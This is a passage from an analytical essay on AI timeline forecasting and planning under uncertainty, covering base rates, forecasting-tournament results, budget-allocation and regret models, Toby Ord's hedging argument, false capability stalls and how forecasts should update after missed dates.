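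The history that Karnofsky cites does not support a further objection, that enthusiasts have always said human-level AI was imminent. Over-optimism about human-level AI was greatest between 1956 and 1973, and after that few experts discussed it as a realistic prospect for the medium term. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell. The record therefore shows one long period of mistaken forecasts about human-level AI, which is much weaker evidence than a failure in every decade would be.

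### What lists of failed prophecies leave out

A disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it. Lehmann mentions a textbook example of survivorship bias, in which people who study only the aircraft that return from battle see only the damage an aircraft can survive. Similarly, anyone who looks back over history will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risks were small or large. Our survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though this is not evidence of danger. The bias also doesn't excuse the failed forecasts of famine, since many people would have lived to describe one, and it has no bearing on whether AI progress will stall.

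Lists of failed prophecies also tend to leave out the warnings that were right. Geologists correctly mapped the danger to Armero before the mudflows of 1985. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed on a treaty to restrict them in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Landau-Taylor counts this among the problems that industry solved, but industry had to comply with the treaty.

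The ozone case also fits the pattern described in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. People who forecast disaster often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent it, so their forecasts turn out too gloomy even when the danger was real. This somewhat supports expecting continuity, but only where people have time to act and can agree on what to do. Commenters on the essay cited disasters that people failed to prevent, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. One pointed out that settling the matter would take a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble. Without one, nobody knows what share of serious warnings come true.

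Many famous technology scares also concerned much smaller dangers than the end of the world. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in the 1880s rightly feared overhead electric wires, which were killing people. A 2008 lawsuit did claim that a new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists had already studied and rejected the idea. With AI, some of the field's most respected researchers are themselves warning of such a catastrophe.

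Landau-Taylor agrees that technology inspired no popular fear of the end of civilisation before 1918. His main cases since then are the interwar fear of new weapons, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted or polluted resources, and global warming. Six failed forecasts are too few for a useful base rate. Laplace's original rule, which starts from an even chance, would give the seventh forecast a 1 in 8 chance of coming true. That number shows how little confidence six cases can justify, though it isn't a serious estimate of the danger from AI.

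Specific forecasts of an AI catastrophe by a date that has now passed are hard to find, although people who warn about AI are also accused of having raised false alarms. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misuse such as disinformation, and had not predicted human extinction. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so that forecast cannot fail before 2043. Some campaigners have probably lost credibility by proposing strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless, but proposing precautions against a possible danger is different from predicting disaster.

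Levy, a philosopher, accepts part of the sceptics' case. People enjoy stories about the end of the world, so they may find serious forecasts of doom more persuasive than they should. He thinks many people who say they expect doom only half believe it. In a 2012 poll, one person in seven around the world said the end was near, but few seem to have changed their lives because of it. Climate scientists, by contrast, hold their evidence to an unusually high standard, and some have decided not to have children, so a taste for doom does not explain their views. Levy thinks it is too soon to say whether the same is true of experts who fear AI.

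His test separates people who believe a forecast from people who are entertained by it, but sincere believers can be wrong. Levy's observation that Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts convinced relatively few experts is more useful to a planner, who could check how many specialists accept a warning, and on what evidence, before comparing it with failed prophecies.

### How bets against AI progress have done

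The best test of continuity as a forecasting rule comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

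| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. The Olympiad result may exaggerate the error, because that question would still have been open if AI had failed. The other three questions had fixed dates, so this problem does not affect them. But all four results partly reflect the same improvement in language models, so the errors are not independent.

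Earlier contests had produced similar errors. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, began commissioning forecasts of AI test scores in 2021. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the first year's results were far above what forecasters had considered likely. By the second year, according to Sarma and colleagues, machine learning researchers had adjusted, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. No AI system solved the hardest problem at the 2025 Olympiad, but *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several had perfect scores in July 2026.

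Expecting continuity worked much better in other parts of the tournament. Superforecasters and specialists both overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

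Across all the questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended recent trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The group's median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Accuracy on these questions also did not show whose longer-term forecasts to believe, because the most and least accurate forecasters gave similar estimates of the risk of human extinction. The next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

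### What base rates can settle

Base rates work well when there are many past cases and the next one resembles them. If a consultancy predicts that AI will halve the number of accountants in a country within two years, a labour ministry can look up how quickly earlier technologies changed similar occupations, and should want strong evidence before expecting anything so fast. But most of the disagreement about transformative AI is over which past cases are comparable. A forecaster who counts the years since AI research began in 1956 will expect a long wait, while one who sees that recent forecasts of AI test scores were often too low will expect progress to come sooner than predicted.

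People who bet on the status quo also need to decide what they expect to stay the same. AI systems have been improving quickly for years, so the status quo for AI is continued rapid improvement. A capability stall would break that trend, and anyone who forecasts one needs specific evidence, such as a shortage of chips or data. In the wider economy, the status quo is growth of a few per cent a year and slow changes in employment. For a plan that covers the next year or two, it is reasonable to expect both trends to continue.

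Over ten years, AI is unlikely to keep improving at its recent pace while the economy goes on much as before. Such progress would probably change the economy a great deal, unless institutions held it back very strongly. If the economy did go on much as before, either AI would have stalled or people would have found little use for what it can do. At least one trend would have to break, and we cannot tell which from base rates alone.

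## How much weight should a slow outcome get in a plan?

An outcome's planning weight is the share of money or effort that a plan gives it, and this depends on more than the outcome's probability. Hospitals buy backup generators even though long power cuts are rare, because a generator does so much good during one. Similarly, a government that sees a 60% chance of transformative AI within ten years should not automatically spend 60% of its preparation budget on that outcome and 40% on a slower one.

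### What matters besides probability

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given outcome occurs. Many people who work on AI risk assume their efforts have the most leverage if AI arrives early, when few others are prepared and the danger of AI taking control is greatest. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions this assumption. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

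The note multiplies how much someone can reduce the chance of an AI takeover by how good the future would be without one. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% better if AI arrived in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast arrival could leave power in a few hands. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 might therefore need to reduce it by 1.5 points if AI arrives in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers can plausibly manage that, so they have more leverage if AI arrives early. Funders probably have more leverage if AI arrives somewhat later, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a hurry. For work on improving a future in which people keep control, leverage is probably highest if AI is more than ten years away.

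These estimates are speculative, and in all three cases AI arrives by 2045. If it never arrives, work that is useful only for controlling it has no leverage, so a planner considering such work should treat "late" and "never" as separate outcomes.

Diminishing returns also affect how much weight a slow outcome should get. The first team a government hires to test AI systems will probably find more problems than the tenth, so at some point the next million pounds will do more good preparing for another outcome, even a less likely one.

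How much to spend now also depends on what can wait. If a task would lose nothing by starting in 2030, it needs little money in 2026, however likely the outcome it serves. Treaties, new institutions and specialist training can take years, so they need money earlier. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply this to problems that a very capable AI might help solve. They argue that if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, searching without it today has limited value, because that work helps only until the AI is ready. But a health ministry that cut its ordinary drug research for this reason would be relying on AI to arrive early, and patients would suffer if it came late.

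Waiting also helps only if it produces useful evidence. Toby Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only blunt and hurried responses remain. He is probably right that certainty will come too late, but weaker evidence can come sooner. METR's report of November 2026 led several forecasters to change their dates considerably, and a ministry with some of its budget uncommitted could have responded too.

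A planner should demand more evidence for a measure that is hard to undo. If AI stalls, a government can reassign staff it has trained much more easily than it can bring back companies its rules have driven out of business.

### Dividing a budget

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates. A funder is dividing a budget between work that helps only if AI arrives early and work that helps only if it arrives late. Early arrival has probability p and leverage a, late arrival has leverage b, and x is the share of the budget that goes to work for early arrival.

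Suppose returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of benefit. The expected benefit is then pa × ln(x) + (1 − p)b × ln(1 − x). At the best split, moving one more pound from either side to the other gains nothing, so pa/x must equal (1 − p)b/(1 − x). Solving for x gives:

**Share for early arrival = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)**

If early arrival has a 60% chance and three times the leverage of late arrival (p = 0.6, a = 3, b = 1), it gets 1.8/2.2 of the budget, or 82%. Late arrival gets 18%, less than half its 40% probability. If the chance of early arrival is only 30%, it still gets 56% of the budget.

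Leverage matters as much as probability. With p at 0.6 and equal leverage, the budget shares match the probabilities. If late arrival has twice the leverage of early arrival, it gets 57% of the budget despite having only a 40% chance. If half of the "late" probability is actually the probability that it never arrives, and the late work would be useless in that case, b falls from 1 to 0.5 and the late share in the original example falls from 18% to 10%.

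The assumption about returns matters even more. If returns are linear, so that doubling the effort doubles the benefit, the funder should put everything on whichever outcome has the higher product of probability and leverage. With leverage of 3 for early arrival and 1 for late arrival, the switch comes at a 25% chance of early arrival, so a rise from 24% to 26% moves all the money from late to early arrival. In the table, leverage stays the same and only the returns change.

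| Returns to effort | Early share if p = 0.3 | Early share if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: doubling the effort doubles the benefit | 100% | 100% |
| Square root: four times the effort doubles the benefit | 62% | 95% |
| Logarithmic: each doubling adds the same benefit | 56% | 82% |
| Steeper: each doubling halves the remaining harm | 53% | 68% |

With a 60% chance of early arrival, the share of spending for late arrival could be anywhere from zero to 32%, depending on a curve that nobody has measured. The logarithmic formula always gives every outcome some money because it treats the first pound spent on anything as enormously valuable, so using it to argue for some spending on late arrival partly assumes the conclusion.

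A small donor can reasonably assume linear returns, because their money hardly changes how much the next pound can do. The assumption is a poor one for a large government or for everyone working on AI risk taken together. A small donor should therefore look at what others already spend. Suppose the ideal split between early and late arrival is 82 to 18, and other funders have spent 85 on early arrival and 5 on late arrival. A newcomer with 10 to spend should put all of it into late arrival, even if they agree that early arrival deserves most of the total.

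This formula doesn't fit measures that help in both cases, because money spent on them counts toward both. A planner can fund the best of those measures first and then divide the rest of the money. A funder needs a different model to decide how to spread its money over the years.

### Whether to prepare at all

Some decisions are closer to a yes or no. In another made-up example, a ministry can spend 10 on preparations that would reduce the damage of AI arriving early from 100 to 30. If AI arrives after the plan ends, or never, the preparations are useless. The table shows the total loss in each case, with regret in brackets. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available.

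| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 40 (regret 0) | 10 (regret 10) |
| Do not prepare | 100 (regret 60) | 0 (regret 0) |

A planner who uses expected value multiplies each loss by its probability. If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected loss is 10 + 30p with preparation and 100p without it, so preparing is better when p is above one in seven, or about 14%. For a ten-year plan, most published forecasts are well above that, so forecasters who disagree strongly about dates could still agree on this decision.

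A planner who distrusts every probability can choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes this rule as limiting the greatest distance from the best possible choice. The ministry's maximum regret is 10 if it prepares and 60 if it doesn't, so under this rule it should prepare.

The regret rule is less pessimistic than planning only for the worst case, which *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes as often too conservative. Suppose preparing cost 50 and reduced the damage from an early arrival of AI from 100 to 45. A ministry that looked only at the worst case would prepare, because it would lose 95 instead of 100. Under the regret rule it would not, because preparing would save only 5 if AI came early and waste 50 if it came late.

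The regret rule also leads to compromise. If the ministry in the table could buy any fraction of the preparations and get the same fraction of the benefits, it would buy six sevenths of them, which would reduce its maximum regret from 10 to about 8.6. If it maximised expected value instead, it would buy all or none.

But the rule ignores probability, so it still recommends preparing when early arrival has only a 1% chance, even though preparing would then cost about ten times as much on average as doing nothing. Its ranking can also change when someone adds an option that the ministry would reject. Suppose the new option is a reckless investment that would gain 100 if AI came late and lose 500 if it came early. This raises the best possible result for late arrival to 100, and regret is measured against that result. The maximum regret is now 110 from preparing and 100 from not preparing, so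 the rule switches to not preparing, although neither option has changed.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, avoids some of these problems. An analyst tests a proposed plan under very many combinations of assumptions, looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plan and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best for any of them.

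Suppose the ministry decides it can accept a loss of up to 50. Preparing meets this standard in both columns, but doing nothing fails if AI comes early. The analyst would then vary the other assumptions. If the preparations prevented only half of the damage, the loss from early arrival would be 60. If they cost 25 instead of 10, the loss would be 55. The plan would fail in either case, whatever the probability of early arrival, so the ministry would learn more from a trial of its preparations than from another forecast.

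In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of the method, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss two difficulties. The first is that the method may rely on hidden probabilities. Preferring a plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures to one that succeeds in 600 makes sense only if the futures are about equally likely, or at least not very unequal in likelihood. The second is explaining why a planner should accept a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one by a standard that already rewards robustness. In the ministry's case, which options count as good enough depends heavily on the limit of 50. With a limit of 35, both would fail.

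A mix of averaging and minimizing regret may suit AI planning best. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes how climate researchers built 100 models from published work. They averaged over the uncertain numbers within each model, because they could attach probabilities to those, and then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models. An AI planner could similarly average over the dates in each forecaster's curve, then look for the plan with the smallest maximum regret across the forecasters.

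In the ministry's case, suppose one forecaster gives early arrival a 75% chance and another gives it 10%. On average, not preparing costs 42.5 more than preparing if the first is right, and preparing costs 3 more if the second is right. The ministry can use both forecasts and prepare without deciding which forecaster to trust.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists choosing a plan that minimises regret, instead of one that maximises impact, as a common mistake. Ord is referring to the feeling of having been a fool, for instance after spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete. People may avoid long projects because they dread this feeling, even when the projects are good bets. The regret rule compares outcomes, not feelings, but it has a similar weakness because it gives a large regret full weight however unlikely it is.

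### The asymmetry of costs

In the ministry's table, being unprepared is much worse than preparing unnecessarily. Sarma and colleagues call the general form of this argument the "asymmetry of costs". If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s would apparently only have paid early for expertise, testing and monitoring that it can use anyway.

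Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed or premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage developers from publishing their models, and make it harder to use today's AI for defence. They can also deter research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Officials tend to underestimate these harms because they are spread over many people and years, whereas a disaster would be vivid and easy to blame on someone.

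Suppose the ministry's preparations include rules that do lasting damage worth 30, whether AI comes early or late. The chance of early arrival needed to justify preparing then rises from 14% to 57%. Several of the forecasts that easily supported the original plan would not support this one.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument can also justify almost any spending, because people can defend any extra safety measure by citing a possible catastrophe. Suppose the ministry considers doubling its budget from 10 to 20, which would reduce the damage from early arrival from 30 to 25. It should refuse, since it would pay 10 to save 5. But if the damage without preparation were 100,000 instead of 100, and each budget reduced it by the same percentage as before, the extra 10 would save 5,000 and be worth paying if the chance of early arrival were above 0.2%.

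The arithmetic still applies when losses are large, but the result depends heavily on whether the measure really prevents 5% of the damage, a figure that may be little more than a guess. The ministry should ask for evidence that the measure works and compare it with other ways of reducing the same danger, because there will usually be more of them than it can afford.

Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for actions that are useful in many futures. They distinguish these from strategies that make sense on only one timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements. They still apply the asymmetry argument to security policy, where they think governments should assume the earlier plausible dates because a dangerous capability matters as soon as it exists. The argument is convincing for testing and monitoring, which cost fairly little and do little harm if premature. It is less convincing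 for restrictions, which are also part of security policy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a similar asymmetry. They think an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress once AI can do research, is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. They accept that progress could also slow and leave AI about as important as the personal computer. They argue that much of the preparation would waste little if that happened, whereas waiting for certainty would leave it too late to prepare.

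One of their examples is a commitment to introduce a safeguard only if tests reveal a particular danger. Until then, the main expense is designing and running the tests. Training civil servants to use AI, another of their proposals, would be useful even if progress stopped. But they also discuss slowing the intelligence explosion through regulation, which could be expensive. The comparison with insurance suits the cheap measures best. A homeowner knows the premium and can be fairly sure the insurer will pay, but a government knows neither the full cost of a new rule nor how much protection it will give.

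### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies, because people will be least prepared for it. Betting on early arrival means acting as if it were certain. In the budget example, giving 82% of the budget to an outcome with a 60% chance is a hedge, though a large one, and giving it 100% is a bet.

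Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to hedge against the early arrival of advanced AI. He tells ministers that they can't use uncertainty to justify picking the most convenient credible date. Wiblin records Ord's example of a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it only plans to evacuate, it will waste the ten years it may have for building.

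People who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake. Ord sees many more appeals for work aimed at very early arrival than for work aimed at late arrival, and he suspects that specialists favor early arrival more than hedging justifies. He is not sure, because nobody can see everything the field is doing.

Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity. It has grown from two founders in 2009 to more than 10,000 members, which shows how slow projects can compound. Research fields, treaties and careers in government also take many years to produce much.

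Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. Since he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Some projects might lose half their value this way, but one that would have done ten times as much good as the alternatives would still do five times as much. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should keep to it about half the time.

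The 80% depends on Ord's forecast. It also leaves out leverage, though he says separately that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now because so few people do it. Suppose a quick project would do 3 units of good if AI arrived within five years and 1 unit if it arrived later. With Ord's 1 in 5 chance of early arrival, the quick project is worth 1.4 units on average. To match that, the book has to be worth at least 1.75 units if it comes out in time. If the chance of early arrival is one in two, the book has to be worth at least 4. Ord's general point still holds, but many fewer books would meet this threshold. He also gave his figures before other forecasters revised theirs in November 2026.

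Longer timelines also change which work makes sense. By 2035, different politicians might be in power, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. Ord therefore advises against relying too much on today's leaders, or giving up principles to please them. He also warns against saying things that would discredit the speaker if AI came late.

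Ord wants somebody to be preparing for each plausible date, with each person choosing which dates to prepare for according to their opportunities. A young official who might lead a regulator in ten years can stay in government while a colleague works on next year's emergency plan. A large organisation can also divide its own work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, combines safety measures that a developer could apply at any time with slower research that may take many years but could make AI much safer.

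### Objections to Ord

A commenter on the Forethought essay accepts that the range of possible dates is wide but thinks most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The commenter puts the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, much higher than Ord's estimate for transformative AI in that time, although the milestones differ. The commenter also thinks work on early arrival has more leverage, because early arrival is more dangerous and is easier to plan for, as less will have changed.

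Another commenter doubts that specialists are even hedging well against early arrival. The commenter thinks they put too much effort into the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, which they may not solve in time, and too little into slowing AI down. The commenter also thinks that almost no research on the other problems AI might cause explains how to solve them if AI arrived soon. If that is right, specialists can talk constantly about early arrival and still do much of their work as if they had decades.

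The most important objection is that work for early arrival also helps if AI comes late, while work for late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. To include this in the budget formula, suppose a fraction t of each pound spent on early arrival also counts towards late arrival, and nothing carries over the other way. The early share is then the original share divided by (1 − t), capped at 100%. With a 30% chance of early arrival, the early share rises from 56% to 75% if a quarter of the work carries over, and to 100% if about 44% does. With a 60% chance, it reaches 100% once about 18% carries over.

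Even people who think AI will probably come late could reasonably devote all their resources to preparing for early arrival, if enough of that work would still be useful in the late case. How much would still be useful depends on the type of work. Forethought's note on leverage points out that researchers who concentrate on early arrival form a community that can later turn to other problems. Their tests, data and experience with current models may also remain useful, unless a very different kind of AI replaces those models.

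An emergency plan for 2028 doesn't also produce the slow projects Ord has in mind, such as a treaty, a new academic field or a generation of experienced regulators. Starting on them in 2035 could be too late for an arrival in 2038. The case for spending the late-arrival share of a budget is strongest for these projects. Other late-arrival work needs much less if it can start later or if early-arrival work will produce it anyway.

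## What should forecasters do when a predicted date passes?

Several forecasters whose predictions inform today's plans now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. If that hasn't happened by the end of the year, they will have to work out whether progress has stalled or is only slower than they expected, revise their probabilities for later years, and answer to people who acted on their forecasts.

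### Two false stalls

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg soon published similar accounts of other leading developers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from bigger pre-training had levelled off. Enlarging this stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had driven much of the progress of the previous few years. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

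The reports were largely right about Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had already scored 142.7. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had released the first such models that September, two months before anyone reported that progress was stalling.

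The record for models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year between 2023 and early 2025, while the record for reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A separate analysis by Epoch AI, covering both kinds, found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024. The field was speeding up when journalists reported that it was slowing down. They had no easy way to check, because Epoch did not publish the index until 2025. Their sources had described the decline of one method, which readers mistook for a decline across the field.

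The second false stall followed the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had set very high expectations. On the first day, a faulty system for choosing between models sent some questions to weaker ones, and users were angry that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model they liked. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and the *New Yorker* ran an article on the possibility that AI might not get much better.

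GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index, and Epoch's trend line for that day is at 150.1. The match slightly overstates how well the trend predicted GPT-5, because Epoch fitted the line later, using 13 models that included GPT-5. But GPT-5 was clearly on trend. It scored about 24 points higher than the original GPT-4, and models released in between had already achieved about 21 of those points. People who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had already seen most of it before GPT-5 came out.

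The index then barely moved for three months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 153.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 155.1 in December, which put the index back on the trend line. METR's task-length measure rose to nearly five hours in the same period.

### Telling a stall from a lull

Sarma and colleagues suggest five kinds of evidence that officials could track. They do not describe how each would look in a stall, but the last two columns of this table follow fairly directly from their reasons for choosing each kind.

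| Area | What to watch | In a lull | In a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Tests that reward general reasoning over memory | No change between releases | Several companies' new models do no better, even on fresh tests |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research work that AI does | Staff keep handing over more work | New models don't lead staff to hand over more |
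| Economic use | Productivity, and adoption beyond first trials | Growth | Growth, as firms catch up with existing systems |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and what they gain | A late data centre or training run | A much larger run that gains very little |
| Sensitive capabilities | Government tests of hacking and biology skills | No change between releases | Several new models with no new skills |

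Economic figures are almost useless for detecting a stall, because companies could spend years learning to use the systems they already have. Investment is not much better. Sarma and colleagues rate it as a robust signal, but mainly of what the industry believes about near-term progress, and investors can be wrong for a long time.

Tests have a different weakness, which is that they stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Many later models bunched together in the high 80s, close to the level of human experts. Anyone who followed only that test would have seen a plateau, even if models were still improving. Test results also go out of date quickly. The indicator table by Sarma and colleagues puts AI well below expert level on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, but another chapter of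 the same study reports that one model scored roughly 85%.

Progress may also stall in some kinds of work and not in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures, including METR's task lengths, sped up when reasoning models arrived. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, based on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch had little early data for it. A stall in open-ended work could go unnoticed for some time if the other three measures kept rising.

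Records of real work help to fill this gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some, and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the main figures. The company's AI agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise could come from staff choosing tasks better.

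Companies' internal measures can also disagree. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch measured for the whole field since late 2024. Mother Jones describes this as much more modest than METR's result. Even with access to Anthropic's data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters probably won't be able to tell from one number whether AI has stalled.

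### How long a stall would take to show

The index can still give a rough idea of how quickly anyone could notice a stall. Epoch AI publishes its trend line with a band that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. A simple rule would be to suspect a stall whenever the record is below the band.

This rule would have raised a false alarm in 2025. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.3 on 7 October. The bottom of the band passed that score about two weeks later and stayed above the record until Gemini 3 Pro was released on 18 November. The rule came close to raising another false alarm in 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June. No model had beaten it when Epoch collected its data on 1 September, by which time the trend line had reached about 165. According to Globaia, which charts Epoch's figures, the record is now 174.

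New records came every seven or eight weeks on average between September 2024 and June 2026, but the longest wait was 15 weeks, so a three-month gap is ordinary.

The trend line for 12 November 2026 is 168.0, and the bottom of the band is 164.5. The current record of 174 is 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule. That is good news for the pace of AI, but it would also hide a stall. If the bottom of the band keeps rising by about 12.8 points a year, as it did in late 2026, the rule would take this long to detect a slowdown that began in November 2026:

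| New pace of progress | If the record had been on the trend line | With the record at 174 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 3 months | 9 months |
| 7 points a year (half the old pace) | 7 months | 20 months |
| 10.5 points a year (three quarters) | 18 months | Over 4 years |

Even if no company improved on today's best model, the rule would not show the stall until about August 2027. These times also assume that Epoch does not refit the line. If it kept refitting the line to include the slower results, the slowdown would look increasingly like the trend. A forecaster should therefore write down the line in advance and compare later models with it.

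A better rule would include new model releases as well as the record. If four leading companies each released a major new model within six months and none beat the old record by more than a point, that would be much stronger evidence of a stall than six months without a release. The evidence would be stronger still if staff at those companies had stopped handing more of their work to AI.

### What a missed date does to a forecast

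Suppose a forecaster gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2050 or never. If 2030 ends without it, the remaining outcomes had only 50% of the original probability between them, so the probability of each doubles to bring the total back to 100%. The chance of arrival after 2050 or never rises from 10% to 20%.

| Arrival | Original forecast | After 2030 passes |
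|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 50% | – |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 40% |
| 2036–2050 | 20% | 40% |
| After 2050 or never | 10% | 20% |

The forecaster's median moves from 2030 to about 2039, if the probability for 2036–2050 is spread evenly. This large shift comes only from ruling out the years that have passed. The same update doubles the chance of arrival within the next five years, from 20% to 40%, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the missed date as proof that AI is not coming soon.

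The same arithmetic applies to published forecasts. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029 and a 24% chance of arriving after January 2037 or never. If January 2029 passed without such a system, the 24% would rise to 33%.

Ruling out the years that have passed is only part of the update, because by 2030 the forecaster will also have seen how AI developed. Suppose the original 50% combined two views. The forecaster gave a 60% chance to a fast view, on which AI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and a 40% chance to a slow view, on which it had a 5% chance. Once 2030 has passed without AI arriving, the probability of the fast view falls to 24%.

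If AI is still improving as quickly as ever when the date passes, and this is four times as likely under the fast view as under the slow view, the probability of the fast view recovers to 56%. If AI has hardly improved for two years, and this is four times as likely under the slow view, that probability falls to about 7%. The pace of progress when the date passes can therefore matter more than the missed date.

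Forecasters should generally expect to become less certain about timing as they push a predicted date back. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that when an event seems likely to happen later than expected, the remaining uncertainty spreads over more years.

Predictable revisions are a sign of bad forecasting, though frequent ones are not. If a forecaster already knows that next year's evidence will probably push the date back, they should move it now. Outsiders can check for this by looking at a long run of revisions. A forecaster who moves the date back by a year every year is failing to learn. If the dates move in both directions, the forecaster may be responding to evidence or overreacting to it.

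### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with many predictions that could be checked before the scenario's dramatic events were due. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first of these in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They write a detailed scenario, later measure how fast real events are following it, and then lengthen or shorten the remaining timeline to match.

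| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| AI's contribution to software research | Rising steadily | Well behind |

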